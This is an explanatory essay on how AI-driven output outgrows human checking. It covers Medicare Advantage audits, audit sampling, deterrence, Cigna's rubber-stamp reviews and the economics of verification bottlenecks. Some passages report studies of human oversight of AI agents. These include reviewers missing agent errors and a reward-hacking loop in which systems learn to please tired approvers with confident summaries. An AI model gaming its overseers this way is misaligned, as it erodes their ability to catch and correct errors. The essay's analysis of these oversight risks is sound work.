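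The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) sets out what insurers may do instead. If an insurer reasonably believes that a code is wrong, it can dispute the claim and ask for the information it needs to decide. If an audit has shown a pattern of improper coding, it can require that doctor to attach supporting records to future claims. Both options put the note in front of the insurer before it decides, but someone then has to read it. Elsewhere, more insurers are adopting automatic downcoding, according to Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*

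Insurers can also avoid judging individual claims by lowering the fees they pay everyone when contracts come up for renewal. Dai and colleagues warn that this would hurt practices that adopt scribes late or can't afford them. In the example, a 2.5% cut would reduce the clinic's bill from $11,800 to about $11,500. The bill from a neighbouring clinic that did the same work but still wrote its own notes would drop from $11,500 to about $11,200.

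## What happens to auditing when output grows faster than the number of auditors?

An auditor can open a patient's record and check whether it supports the bill, which an insurer's program can't do if it receives only the claim. But reading records takes time, and budgets for auditors rarely grow as fast as the number of bills. The US government has for years had too few auditors for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and AI scribes that record more diagnoses would add to the work.

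### Why sicker members bring in more money

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member instead of paying for each treatment. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit from healthy members and have a reason to avoid sick ones, on whom they would lose money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore adjusts the amount. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that CMS starts from the average cost of covering someone in Medicare, then raises or lowers the payment based on members' demographics and the diagnoses doctors reported the year before.

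Suppose the payment for a typical member is $12,000 a year and a certain diagnosis adds $3,000. The extra money covers the expected cost of care if the member has the disease, but the insurer receives it even if she doesn't. An insurer therefore earns more by reporting every diagnosis it can find, including conditions that nobody is treating.

CMS checks these diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. CMS selects some of an insurer's members, lists the conditions that raised their payments and asks for medical records to support them. Certified medical coders then review the records, according to CMS's *RADV Questions and Answers* (2026). Each condition needs only one valid record, which is a signed note from a face-to-face visit in the relevant year. The coders can't tell whether the patient had the documented disease, so a note that wrongly records heart failure will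 pass.

### The backlog and the plan to clear it

In May 2025, CMS (2025) acknowledged that it was several years behind on its audits. It had last recovered significant overpayments after auditing payments for 2007. Its completed audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5% to 8%. Federal estimates put overpayments at about $17 billion a year, and MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, thought they could be as high as $43 billion. MedPAC has since estimated that they could reach $76 billion in 2026, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

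These estimates measure different things. The $17 billion is for diagnoses that medical records don't support. MedPAC compares spending in Medicare Advantage with what traditional Medicare would have spent, so its figure can include payments for well-documented diagnoses, which an audit of records wouldn't recover. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, reports a growing public debate over how to make that comparison.

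CMS announced a plan to complete all the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. It would audit every eligible contract, meaning an agreement with an insurer that covers one or more health plans, and hire many more coders:

| | Before | Planned in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts audited per year | About 60 | About 550 |
| Members sampled per contract | 35 | 35 to 200 |
| Medical coders | 40 | About 2,000 |

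Under the old system, CMS would have checked about 2,100 members a year. CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) assigns a sample of 200 members to each of the ten largest contracts. It divides the rest into three equal groups by size, with samples of 100, 50 and 35 members per contract. For 550 contracts, that comes to about 35,300 members for each year of payments, or about 17 times as many as under the old system.

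### What CMS had achieved by late 2026

CMS started auditing all eligible contracts in the summer of 2025, beginning with payments for 2019, but it missed its deadline. It opened the audits for 2020 in March 2026 and those for 2021 in May (CMS, 2026). Insurers have until February 5, 2027 to submit records for 2024. CMS's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) Audit Schedule* put the start of the 2023 audits in November 2026 and that of the 2022 audits in January 2027, a year after CMS had hoped to finish.

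Some of the delay came from insurers' objections. CMS had cut the time for submitting records from five months to three, then restored it after insurers complained, according to a January memo to them, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026). The memo said that recoveries for 2011 to 2013 would begin "soon", that CMS still planned to buy an AI tool to support its coders, and that human coders would make every decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment.

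CMS had promised the 2,000 coders by September 1, 2025. When Healthcare Dive asked in early 2026 whether CMS had hired any, a spokesperson didn't answer, but said discussions about additional coders were "ongoing". If CMS still had only 40 coders, each working 1,800 hours a year, and opened audits every three months as planned, the coders would have about half an hour per member. An insurer can submit up to six records for a member with three audited conditions, which would leave as little as five minutes per record.

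The inspector general of HHS, the department that includes CMS, audits some plans separately. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that two of these audits found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. That is almost $90 million a year, or about half a percent of the $17 billion estimate.

The government could also reduce the need for audits by changing what it pays for. In January 2026 it proposed calculating payments without diagnoses that weren't linked to care, which would remove the reward for searching old charts. But by September it had weakened or dropped some of its biggest proposed reforms of Medicare Advantage, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Oz*.

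### The fight over extrapolation

The amount an audit recovers depends heavily on whether CMS may extrapolate, meaning apply the error rate in the sample to members it didn't check. If a contract has 20,000 members and 10% of them have an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000, the insurer has been overpaid $6 million. A sample of 200 members would contain about 20 such diagnoses. The insurer would owe about $6 million with extrapolation, but only $60,000, or 1% of the overpayment, without it.

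In 2023 CMS issued a rule that allowed extrapolation and was expected to bring in $4.7 billion more over a decade. Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, sued. CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using data from traditional Medicare, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. Humana's main technical argument was that the audits had to correct for this.

On September 25, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on different grounds. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) explains that, between the proposal and the final rule, CMS changed its reasons for omitting the correction without giving the public adequate notice and a chance to comment. The judge didn't decide whether the correction was necessary, so insurers could argue again that it was, even if CMS fixes the procedure.

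The government appealed in November 2025. *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, a page on Georgetown Law's health lawsuit tracker, lists briefs up to May 2026 but no ruling. In late August, CMS described the appeal as pending. CMS has designed its audits of 2024 payments so that it can calculate extrapolated amounts, but in August it hadn't decided whether to collect them.

If insurers repay only for the members CMS checked, the audits can recover very little. Even if insurers had been overpaid $3,000 for each of the 35,300 sampled members, they would repay $106 million, about 0.6% of $17 billion. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits that it estimates could yield about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That would be about $255,000 per sampled member, so CMS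 must be assuming insurers would also repay money for members it never checked. The proposal is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

### How many records an auditor needs

Extrapolation works because a random sample can measure a common error without growing much as the volume of work grows. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong and an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

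- margin = 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

The total number of decisions doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only when the sample is a large share of the total, because fewer decisions are then left unchecked. The table shows how many records an auditor needs to check to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points.

| Total decisions | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 464 |
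| 10,000 | 796 |
| 1 million | 864 |
| 100 million | 865 |

If AI increases a hospital system's output from 1 million decisions to 100 million, the auditor needs to sample only one more record. A fault that affects many decisions is also easy to notice. If a scribe makes the same mistake in 5% of notes, a random sample of 200 notes will almost certainly include an example.

Each sample measures only the group it came from, and CMS wants a result for every contract. Sampling 865 members from each of 550 contracts would require about 476,000 members, more than 13 times its planned total, so CMS has to accept smaller, less precise samples. At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a sample of 200 and about 10 points for a sample of 35, which is as large as the rate itself.

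A regulator that wants to avoid overcharging insurers loses money when its estimates are imprecise. For the contract with 20,000 members, a sample of 200 with 20 errors gives a range of roughly 6% to 14% for the error rate. If the regulator collected only the low end, it would recover about $3.5 million of the $6 million. A sample of 2,000 would raise that to about $5.2 million, so in this example the extra 1,800 checks would easily pay for themselves.

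### Errors that a sample misses

As with the 500 test cases for breach letters, finding no errors in a sample only limits how high the error rate can be. If an auditor checks 200 records and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%. That could mean up to about 150,000 errors in 10 million decisions.

A regulator may care more about the number of people harmed than about the error rate. To be 95% confident that 10 million decisions contain no more than 1,000 errors, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 records and find no errors. For 100 million decisions and the same limit, the number rises to about 300,000. The sample therefore has to grow in proportion to output to hold the number of errors to the same limit.

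Rare errors can also do most of the damage. Imagine an insurer whose software makes two kinds of mistake in 10 million decisions:

| | Minor billing error | Wrongly refused treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of each | $30 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $3 million | $50 million |
| Expected number in a sample of 200 | 2 | 0.02 |

An auditor who checks 200 decisions will probably find a couple of billing errors and has a 98% chance of finding none of the refusals. The audit report would then describe only a minor billing problem. Auditors can improve their odds by checking more of the decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as refusals of expensive treatment, but only if they can tell in advance which decisions those are.

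Deliberately hidden errors are a different problem, because an auditor may read the record and see nothing wrong. If auditors recognise only a share *q* of the errors in a sample, they measure *q* × *e* instead of *e*. When someone invents symptoms in a note to match a diagnosis, *q* may be close to zero. CMS's coders could then read the records of every member in the country without finding the fraud. They would need evidence that the note's author doesn't control, such as a laboratory result or a conversation with the patient.

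### When cheating pays

Audits can still prevent errors they never find, if people fear getting caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. Someone who cares only about money will cheat when:

- gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an insurer can afford to audit 10,000 claims a year, and its auditors recognise every inflated claim they audit. A clinic gains $30 by billing a visit one level too high and pays $5,000 if caught. The next table shows what happens as the number of claims grows while the audit budget stays fixed.

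| Claims per year | Chance of an audit | Expected penalty | Penalty needed to cancel a $30 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | $50 | $3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | $5 | $30,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | $0.50 | $300,000 |

If the law and the auditors stay the same, cheating loses the clinic $20 on average at 1 million claims but makes it $25 on average at 10 million.

Most doctors wouldn't cheat even if it paid, but the same calculation affects how much an honest organisation spends on avoiding mistakes. A hospital that gains $30 from each inflated claim and expects to lose 50 cents for it has little financial reason to pay someone to check whether its software overstates diagnoses.

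Recovering overpayments does not deter cheating by itself, because a penalty equal to the gain leaves cheating profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. Medicare Advantage comes close to this without extrapolation, since the insurer in the earlier example keeps $5.94 million of its $6 million unless the government also brings a fraud case. If every contract were audited with full extrapolation, the insurer would expect to repay roughly what it gained. That would remove the profit from unsupported diagnoses, but the insurer would expect a loss only if there were also a fine.

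If a regulator raises penalties in proportion to volume, they quickly become unreasonable, as the table shows. Auditors can't always distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one, and a $300,000 fine for a $30 error could close a small practice that was just unlucky. A business also can't pay more than it owns, so above a certain level, a larger fine doesn't add any deterrence.

Targeted audits can catch more inflated claims with the same budget. Suppose a program flags 200,000 of the 10 million claims as suspicious, and these include 60% of the inflated ones. If the insurer spends all 10,000 audits on flagged claims, it checks 5% of them. An inflated claim then has a 3% chance of detection (60% of 5%) instead of 0.1%. The expected penalty rises from $5 to $150, and the $5,000 fine deters cheating again.

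CMS now targets its audits in a similar way. For 2024 payments, it used two statistical models to predict which members' payments would fall most after an audit. It then sampled at random only from members who ranked in the top quarter nationally on at least one model. This should find more errors per record than sampling from all members. But CMS can't use the results to estimate how common errors are among members outside this group, and it can extrapolate only to the group it sampled from.

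Targeting works less well once people learn what triggers an audit. In the example, an inflated claim that the program doesn't flag has no chance of detection. A billing company could use AI to test thousands of variations until it found ones that looked ordinary. The insurer could reserve 2,000 of its audits for random claims, but an inflated claim that wasn't flagged would still face an expected penalty of only $1, too little to deter anyone. The random audits would still be useful, because a rising error rate among unflagged claims would show that people had learned to avoid being flagged.

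### What a human reviewer catches

All these calculations depend on whether auditors recognise the errors they see. Three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) suggest that people checking the work of AI agents often don't. The Microsoft researchers recruited 12 people for each study, all employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents. The agent searched websites, and its interface showed every step along with screenshots.

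In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this in only three cases, and still didn't reach the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the steps, catching 39% of wrong answers. They caught 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier questions.

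For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around that list and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
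| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48, and the detailed results imply that both came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. The new design made participants faster and more confident, but they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, and none was a professional auditor. But if reviewers miss 11 errors in every 24, finding no errors in 200 records only limits the true error rate to about 2.7%, instead of 1.5%. In 10 million decisions, that limit would allow about 270,000 errors.

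Professionals also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at one company. The developers found it hard to review all the code the agents wrote, so they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is sensible under a deadline, but a reviewer who relies on the tests won't catch the errors they miss.

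### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automated industrial systems. Operators who rarely step in lose practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they must intervene.

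Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence for several ways in which this could happen with AI agents:

- People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which developers call approval fatigue.
- They tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.
- They take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs that an answer is accurate.
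- Those who hand over a task get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it well enough to judge the result.

They also describe a possible feedback loop, a form of reward hacking in which the verifier is a person. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that hide the difficult parts, and later reviewers will find even less to question.

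Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because someone using a search engine judges a page it returns, whereas an agent's overseer has to follow a long plan while the agent carries it out. They also point out that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Both points are reasonable, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports or from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't show how quickly or how much a medical coder's skills would fade.

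An organisation could measure this directly by planting known errors among the records its reviewers check. The share they catch is an estimate of *q*, and a fall over a shift or a year would show that their attention or skill was declining. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's. They warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. All of these measures take up reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

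Governments have begun to treat this shortage as a safety risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They also note that work in fields such as law needs a qualified practitioner to assess it, so software checks alone wouldn't remove the bottleneck there.

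### A doctor's review in 1.2 seconds

Rules that require human review don't ensure that anyone reads the file. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, which later began automatic downcoding, used a program to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the insurer considered acceptable for that diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the program passed the claim to a doctor to sign the refusal.

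Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over those two months. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could sign off 50 claims in about ten seconds.

Cigna said the system sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. For a simple mismatch between two codes, a doctor may have little to add. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a mistake in the program's list would have reached the patient uncorrected. The doctor's signature gave the false impression that a second check had taken place.

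A program that checked Cigna's records against the legal requirement would probably have passed these refusals, since each had a licensed doctor's name and a time of approval. A stricter rule could require at least two minutes per claim, which would have raised the total review time from 100 hours to 10,000. But software can measure only how long a file stays open, and a doctor could open 50 at once. A regulator would learn more by slipping in test claims whose codes don't match but whose files clearly justify the treatment, because a doctor who refuses those almost certainly hasn't read them.

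## What follows if some sectors automate much faster than others?

When Cigna refused claims in bulk, software did nearly all the work and a doctor only had to sign. AI is creating similar imbalances elsewhere by speeding up some tasks in a job far more than others, and some organisations more than the agencies that supervise them. The slow steps then limit how much work gets done, and they are often the steps where someone checks the work.

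### Where the gains are

OpenAI found that coding agents' success rates vary widely across the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Without human help, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Both kinds of work take place in one company, so regulation is unlikely to explain the gap.

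The agents' estimated success rate also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may not come from better agents.

Formal proof now takes much less work too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Earlier, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

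The new guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. They rule out crashes and memory misuse under those conditions, but not wrong answers.

In science, testing is often the slow step. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), and there was substantial demand for help verifying AI's output. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps less with laboratory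 work. These are scientists' own estimates, but a growing backlog is what one would expect if hypotheses had become quicker to produce but not to test.

Health care has shown smaller gains so far. The San Francisco doctors who used AI scribes saw 0.8 more patients a week than their colleagues. Finance has many rules that a program can test, but some financial judgements take years to prove right or wrong. For example, a fund can report steady profits for a long time while building up the risk of a ruinous loss.

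### How two hours of review limit a ten-hour job

Suppose a compliance report takes eight hours to prepare and two hours for an expert to review. An office of ten people has 400 working hours a week, enough to finish 40 reports. If AI then does the preparation almost instantly, each report needs only two hours of human time, and the office could finish up to 200 a week, five times as many.

If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making the AI faster doesn't raise the limit, because people still have to work the remaining hours.

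The office reaches the limit only if everyone switches to reviewing reports. Before automation, eight people prepared reports and two reviewed them, and the eight may not have the expertise to review.

| After AI takes over preparation | Hours of review per week | Finished reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers carry on, and the other eight leave | 80 | 40 |
| Four of the eight learn to review | 240 | 120 |
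| All ten people review | 400 | 200 |
| All ten review, but only 44% of drafts are good enough | 400 | 88 |

The 44% comes from a test of coding agents in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. If rejecting a bad draft takes as long as approving a good one, each finished report needs about 4.5 hours of review, and the gain falls from fivefold to 2.2-fold.

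Forecasts for science follow similar arithmetic. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. According to a Chinese news article about the report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new project. The article says output would roughly double in statistics and computer science, which is about the gain that halving the human hours would produce. It gives a sixteenfold increase only for the case where AI automates the whole process.

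Automation also increases what an organisation gains by reducing review. Before AI, skipping the two-hour review would have raised the office's output by 25%, because each report would have taken eight hours instead of ten. Once AI does the preparation, halving the review time doubles output, and skipping the review means human time no longer limits output.

It's hard to tell how often people already skip the check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so we can't assume the remaining two-thirds went unchecked.

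### Rising costs and weak links

The economist William Baumol described a related problem in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did in the nineteenth century. Musicians' pay has still risen, because musicians could otherwise take jobs in industries where productivity and wages have grown. Live music has therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and often use it to explain rising costs in health care and education.

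The same thing could happen to review. Suppose a report takes eight hours to prepare and two to review, all at $50 an hour. Review then costs $100 of the $500 total, or 20%. If AI prepares the report for $4 and demand for reviewers raises their pay to $75 an hour, the total falls to $154, but review makes up 97% of it. A manager who wants to save more would have to spend less on review.

Weak-link models of growth apply this idea to a whole economy. They treat the steps of production as complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If AI proposes 1,000 promising drugs a year but laboratories can test only 100 and a regulator can assess only ten, then ten reach a decision. Doubling the proposals might improve the quality of those ten but wouldn't increase their number. Catalini and colleagues cite Jones and Tonetti (2026), who show that automation can produce explosive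 growth only if it removes every weak link.

Economists disagree about how long the tasks that AI can't yet do will hold back growth. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on, so that output grows with computing power. Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, partly because many tasks lack a clear measure of success that AI could learn from. He made this estimate before AI agents doubled their success rate on OpenAI's research tasks within seven months.

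### A model in which verification is the weak link

Catalini and colleagues build a model in which the weak link is checking AI's work. A firm gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person, and this cost falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is:

- cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until a mistake would show ÷ reviewer's experience

A programming error may show in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experts can check work faster because they can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more. If one reviewer works twice as fast as another for three times the hourly pay, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

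The model then sorts tasks into four zones, according to whether AI is cheaper than a person and whether the check costs less than the firm or its customers will pay for it. The percentages in the table are invented to show what happens when AI gets cheaper while people's capacity to verify stays the same.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper? | Is checking affordable? | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
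|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35% | 43% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25% | 37% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15% | 7% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 25% | 13% |

Checking a breach letter against the 60-day limit belongs in the safe industrial zone. A long-term treatment plan could fall in the runaway risk zone if AI can write it in seconds but nobody will know for years whether it was right.

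The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the table, it grows from 10 percentage points (60 − 50) to 30 (80 − 50). The gap understates the problem because it also subtracts tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone itself, which here grows from 25% to 37% of tasks.

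They argue that firms will deploy AI in that zone anyway, because doing so becomes "privately rational". Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly refuses treatment in 1% of cases. Each mistake does $20,000 of harm, of which the insurer pays $2,000, and a check that would catch it costs $100 per case. Without the check, the insurer expects to lose $20 per case, so skipping it saves $80. But the total expected harm is $200 per case, twice the cost of the check, and patients bear most of it.

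Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work passes every automated test and looks sound until the damage appears. One of their examples, Zillow, fits this poorly. The property company shut its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing software had overvalued houses. Zillow bore much of the loss itself, so the case is better evidence of overconfidence than of a firm profiting at others' expense.

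### What the model derives and what it assumes

Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions. First, AI can eventually do every task cheaply if computing power keeps growing, while human experience limits how much people can verify. Second, people's capacity to verify shrinks if automation takes away the work they learn from. Third, AI systems drift from what people intend unless people keep correcting them, and the drift gets worse as the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify widens. Fourth, bigger budgets for checking, more practice and quicker feedback all help.

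The four results have short proofs because they follow almost directly from the formulas. Catalini and colleagues argue for the claim about private rationality in words, without a formal proof. Whether it holds depends on how much of the damage a firm has to pay for, which differs between sectors.

The argument's most important assumption is that verification depends on human time. Using AI to check AI would reduce that time, but the argument assumes a heavy penalty for doing so because the two systems would share blind spots. Models do share errors, but nobody has measured whether the penalty is as large as the argument requires.

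With Claude's software proofs, more computing power made checking easier. A small proof checker works differently from the model that wrote the proof, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a software test, the paper counts that check as part of doing the work and no longer as verification. This makes it partly true by definition that human verification is the bottleneck. How much work the bottleneck holds up depends on how many checks machines can take over, which the paper's model doesn't predict.

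The rest is untested. Catalini and colleagues don't fit the model to data, so it can't be used to estimate how fast the gap is growing or how quickly AI systems would drift.

### Does a slow sector limit the harm?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations want evidence that a system is reliable and regulators often require it. They also expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, much as in the office where all ten people review.

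The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument about growth. Health care, education and government make up a large part of the economy and change slowly. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of approvals would still limit how many reached patients. If Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen are right, the lag holds back AI's harms as well as its benefits and gives overseers time to learn from small failures.

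Catalini and colleagues instead expect the lag to put pressure on firms to skip the check, because firms still compete for AI's gains when checking is difficult. The office example supports this, since cutting an hour of review is worth far more after automation than before.

The consequences depend largely on whether the check comes before or after the action. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a backlog delays good and bad drugs alike. Medicare pays insurers first and audits them years later, so an audit backlog doesn't delay any payments.

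Suppose an agency can examine 1,000 files a year, and AI lets companies increase their filings from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. After three years, 3,000 files are waiting. If companies need approval first, each new applicant waits three years. If the agency pays before examining files, it has made 3,000 payments that nobody has examined. The agency could avoid the backlog by spending half as long on each file, but its short published waiting times wouldn't show the reduced scrutiny.

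Longer waits for approval would support the view of Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen, while less time per review would support that of Catalini and colleagues. Cigna's refusals show that reviews can become almost meaningless even in a heavily regulated sector and with fairly simple software.

The speed of AI adoption also varies within a regulated sector. Hospitals have adopted AI scribes quickly, while programs that apply cancer guidelines still aren't ready for clinical use. A scribe seems low-risk because a doctor signs each note, but together the notes affect billions of dollars in payments. In January 2026, CMS was still only planning to buy an AI tool for its audits. The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may apply to treatment decisions but not to the paperwork that determines what those decisions cost. Oversight would then fall behind first in billing and record-keeping.

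### Attention moves to what machines can measure

Uneven automation can also change which parts of a job people care about. Economists have long argued that if an employer rewards only the measurable parts of a job, workers neglect the rest. Companies can respond to regulators in the same way. Wu (2025), cited by Catalini and colleagues, found that when a regulation relies on a specific test, such as a crash test with a dummy, companies without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly design for the test rather than the broader goal.

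In a hospital's privacy office, a program could report every morning that 100% of breach letters met the 60-day limit. Nobody could produce a similar daily figure for the requirement to send letters "without unreasonable delay", because someone has to investigate the reasons for each delay. If managers set budgets by such figures, they may cut investigators even though the program has saved the office time. Managers who also value the investigations could instead give the saved hours to the investigators.

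Catalini and colleagues also expect wages to fall for work that is difficult but easy to measure, and to rise for people whose work is hard to measure and for those willing to take responsibility for AI's output. An auditor who mostly compares codes with notes could earn less, while one who can tell whether a note is true would become more valuable.

### Fewer juniors, fewer reviewers

The two reviewers in the office probably learned to spot a bad report by preparing hundreds of them. If AI prepares every report, their successors won't get that practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and represent it with a simple equation:

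- yearly change in experience = practice − the share of experience that fades

If staff get 1,000 hours of practice a year and lose 10% of their accumulated experience each year, their experience levels off at 10,000 hours. If automation then cuts practice to 200 hours a year, their experience falls slowly towards 2,000 hours, and is still about 6,900 hours after five years and 4,900 after ten. In the model, verification costs more as experience falls, so each check would cost about twice as much after ten years if wages stayed the same.

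There is some evidence that the first step, fewer young people getting a start, is happening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whom Catalini and colleagues cite, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other work. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment held steady or grew where people use it to support their own judgement. It's too early to know whether the losses will leave fewer competent reviewers.

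Research on surgery suggests how the loss could occur. Beane (2019) found that when hospitals introduced surgical robots, trainees got less practice in ordinary operations, and some had to find unofficial ways to learn. Surgeons still control these robots, so AI that does the whole task could reduce practice further.

The equation probably overstates the loss in one respect. It includes what people learn from doing the work and practising on simulated cases, but not from reviewing, although people can learn a good deal by finding and correcting mistakes. How much they learn may depend on whether they later find out if they were right. A junior who approves AI-written reports all day without hearing which ones were wrong would learn little.

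Experienced reviewers face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Each time an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data, so the system gradually learns to do the work the expert was paid for. An expert who refuses to make corrections gains little, because a competitor can make them instead. If the AI learns everything the expert knows, an organisation may need fewer experts. But the AI learns mainly from cases experts have already seen, and when a new kind of error appears, the organisation may have nobody left with the experience to recognise it.

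## What could keep oversight in step with automated compliance?

In January 2026 Utah announced the first pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic. The pilot is still tiny, but Mello (2026) explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* why demand could grow: many patients struggle to see a doctor, many long-term prescriptions barely change, and doctors aren't paid for renewals they handle by email. Checking a million renewals at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for 46 doctors.

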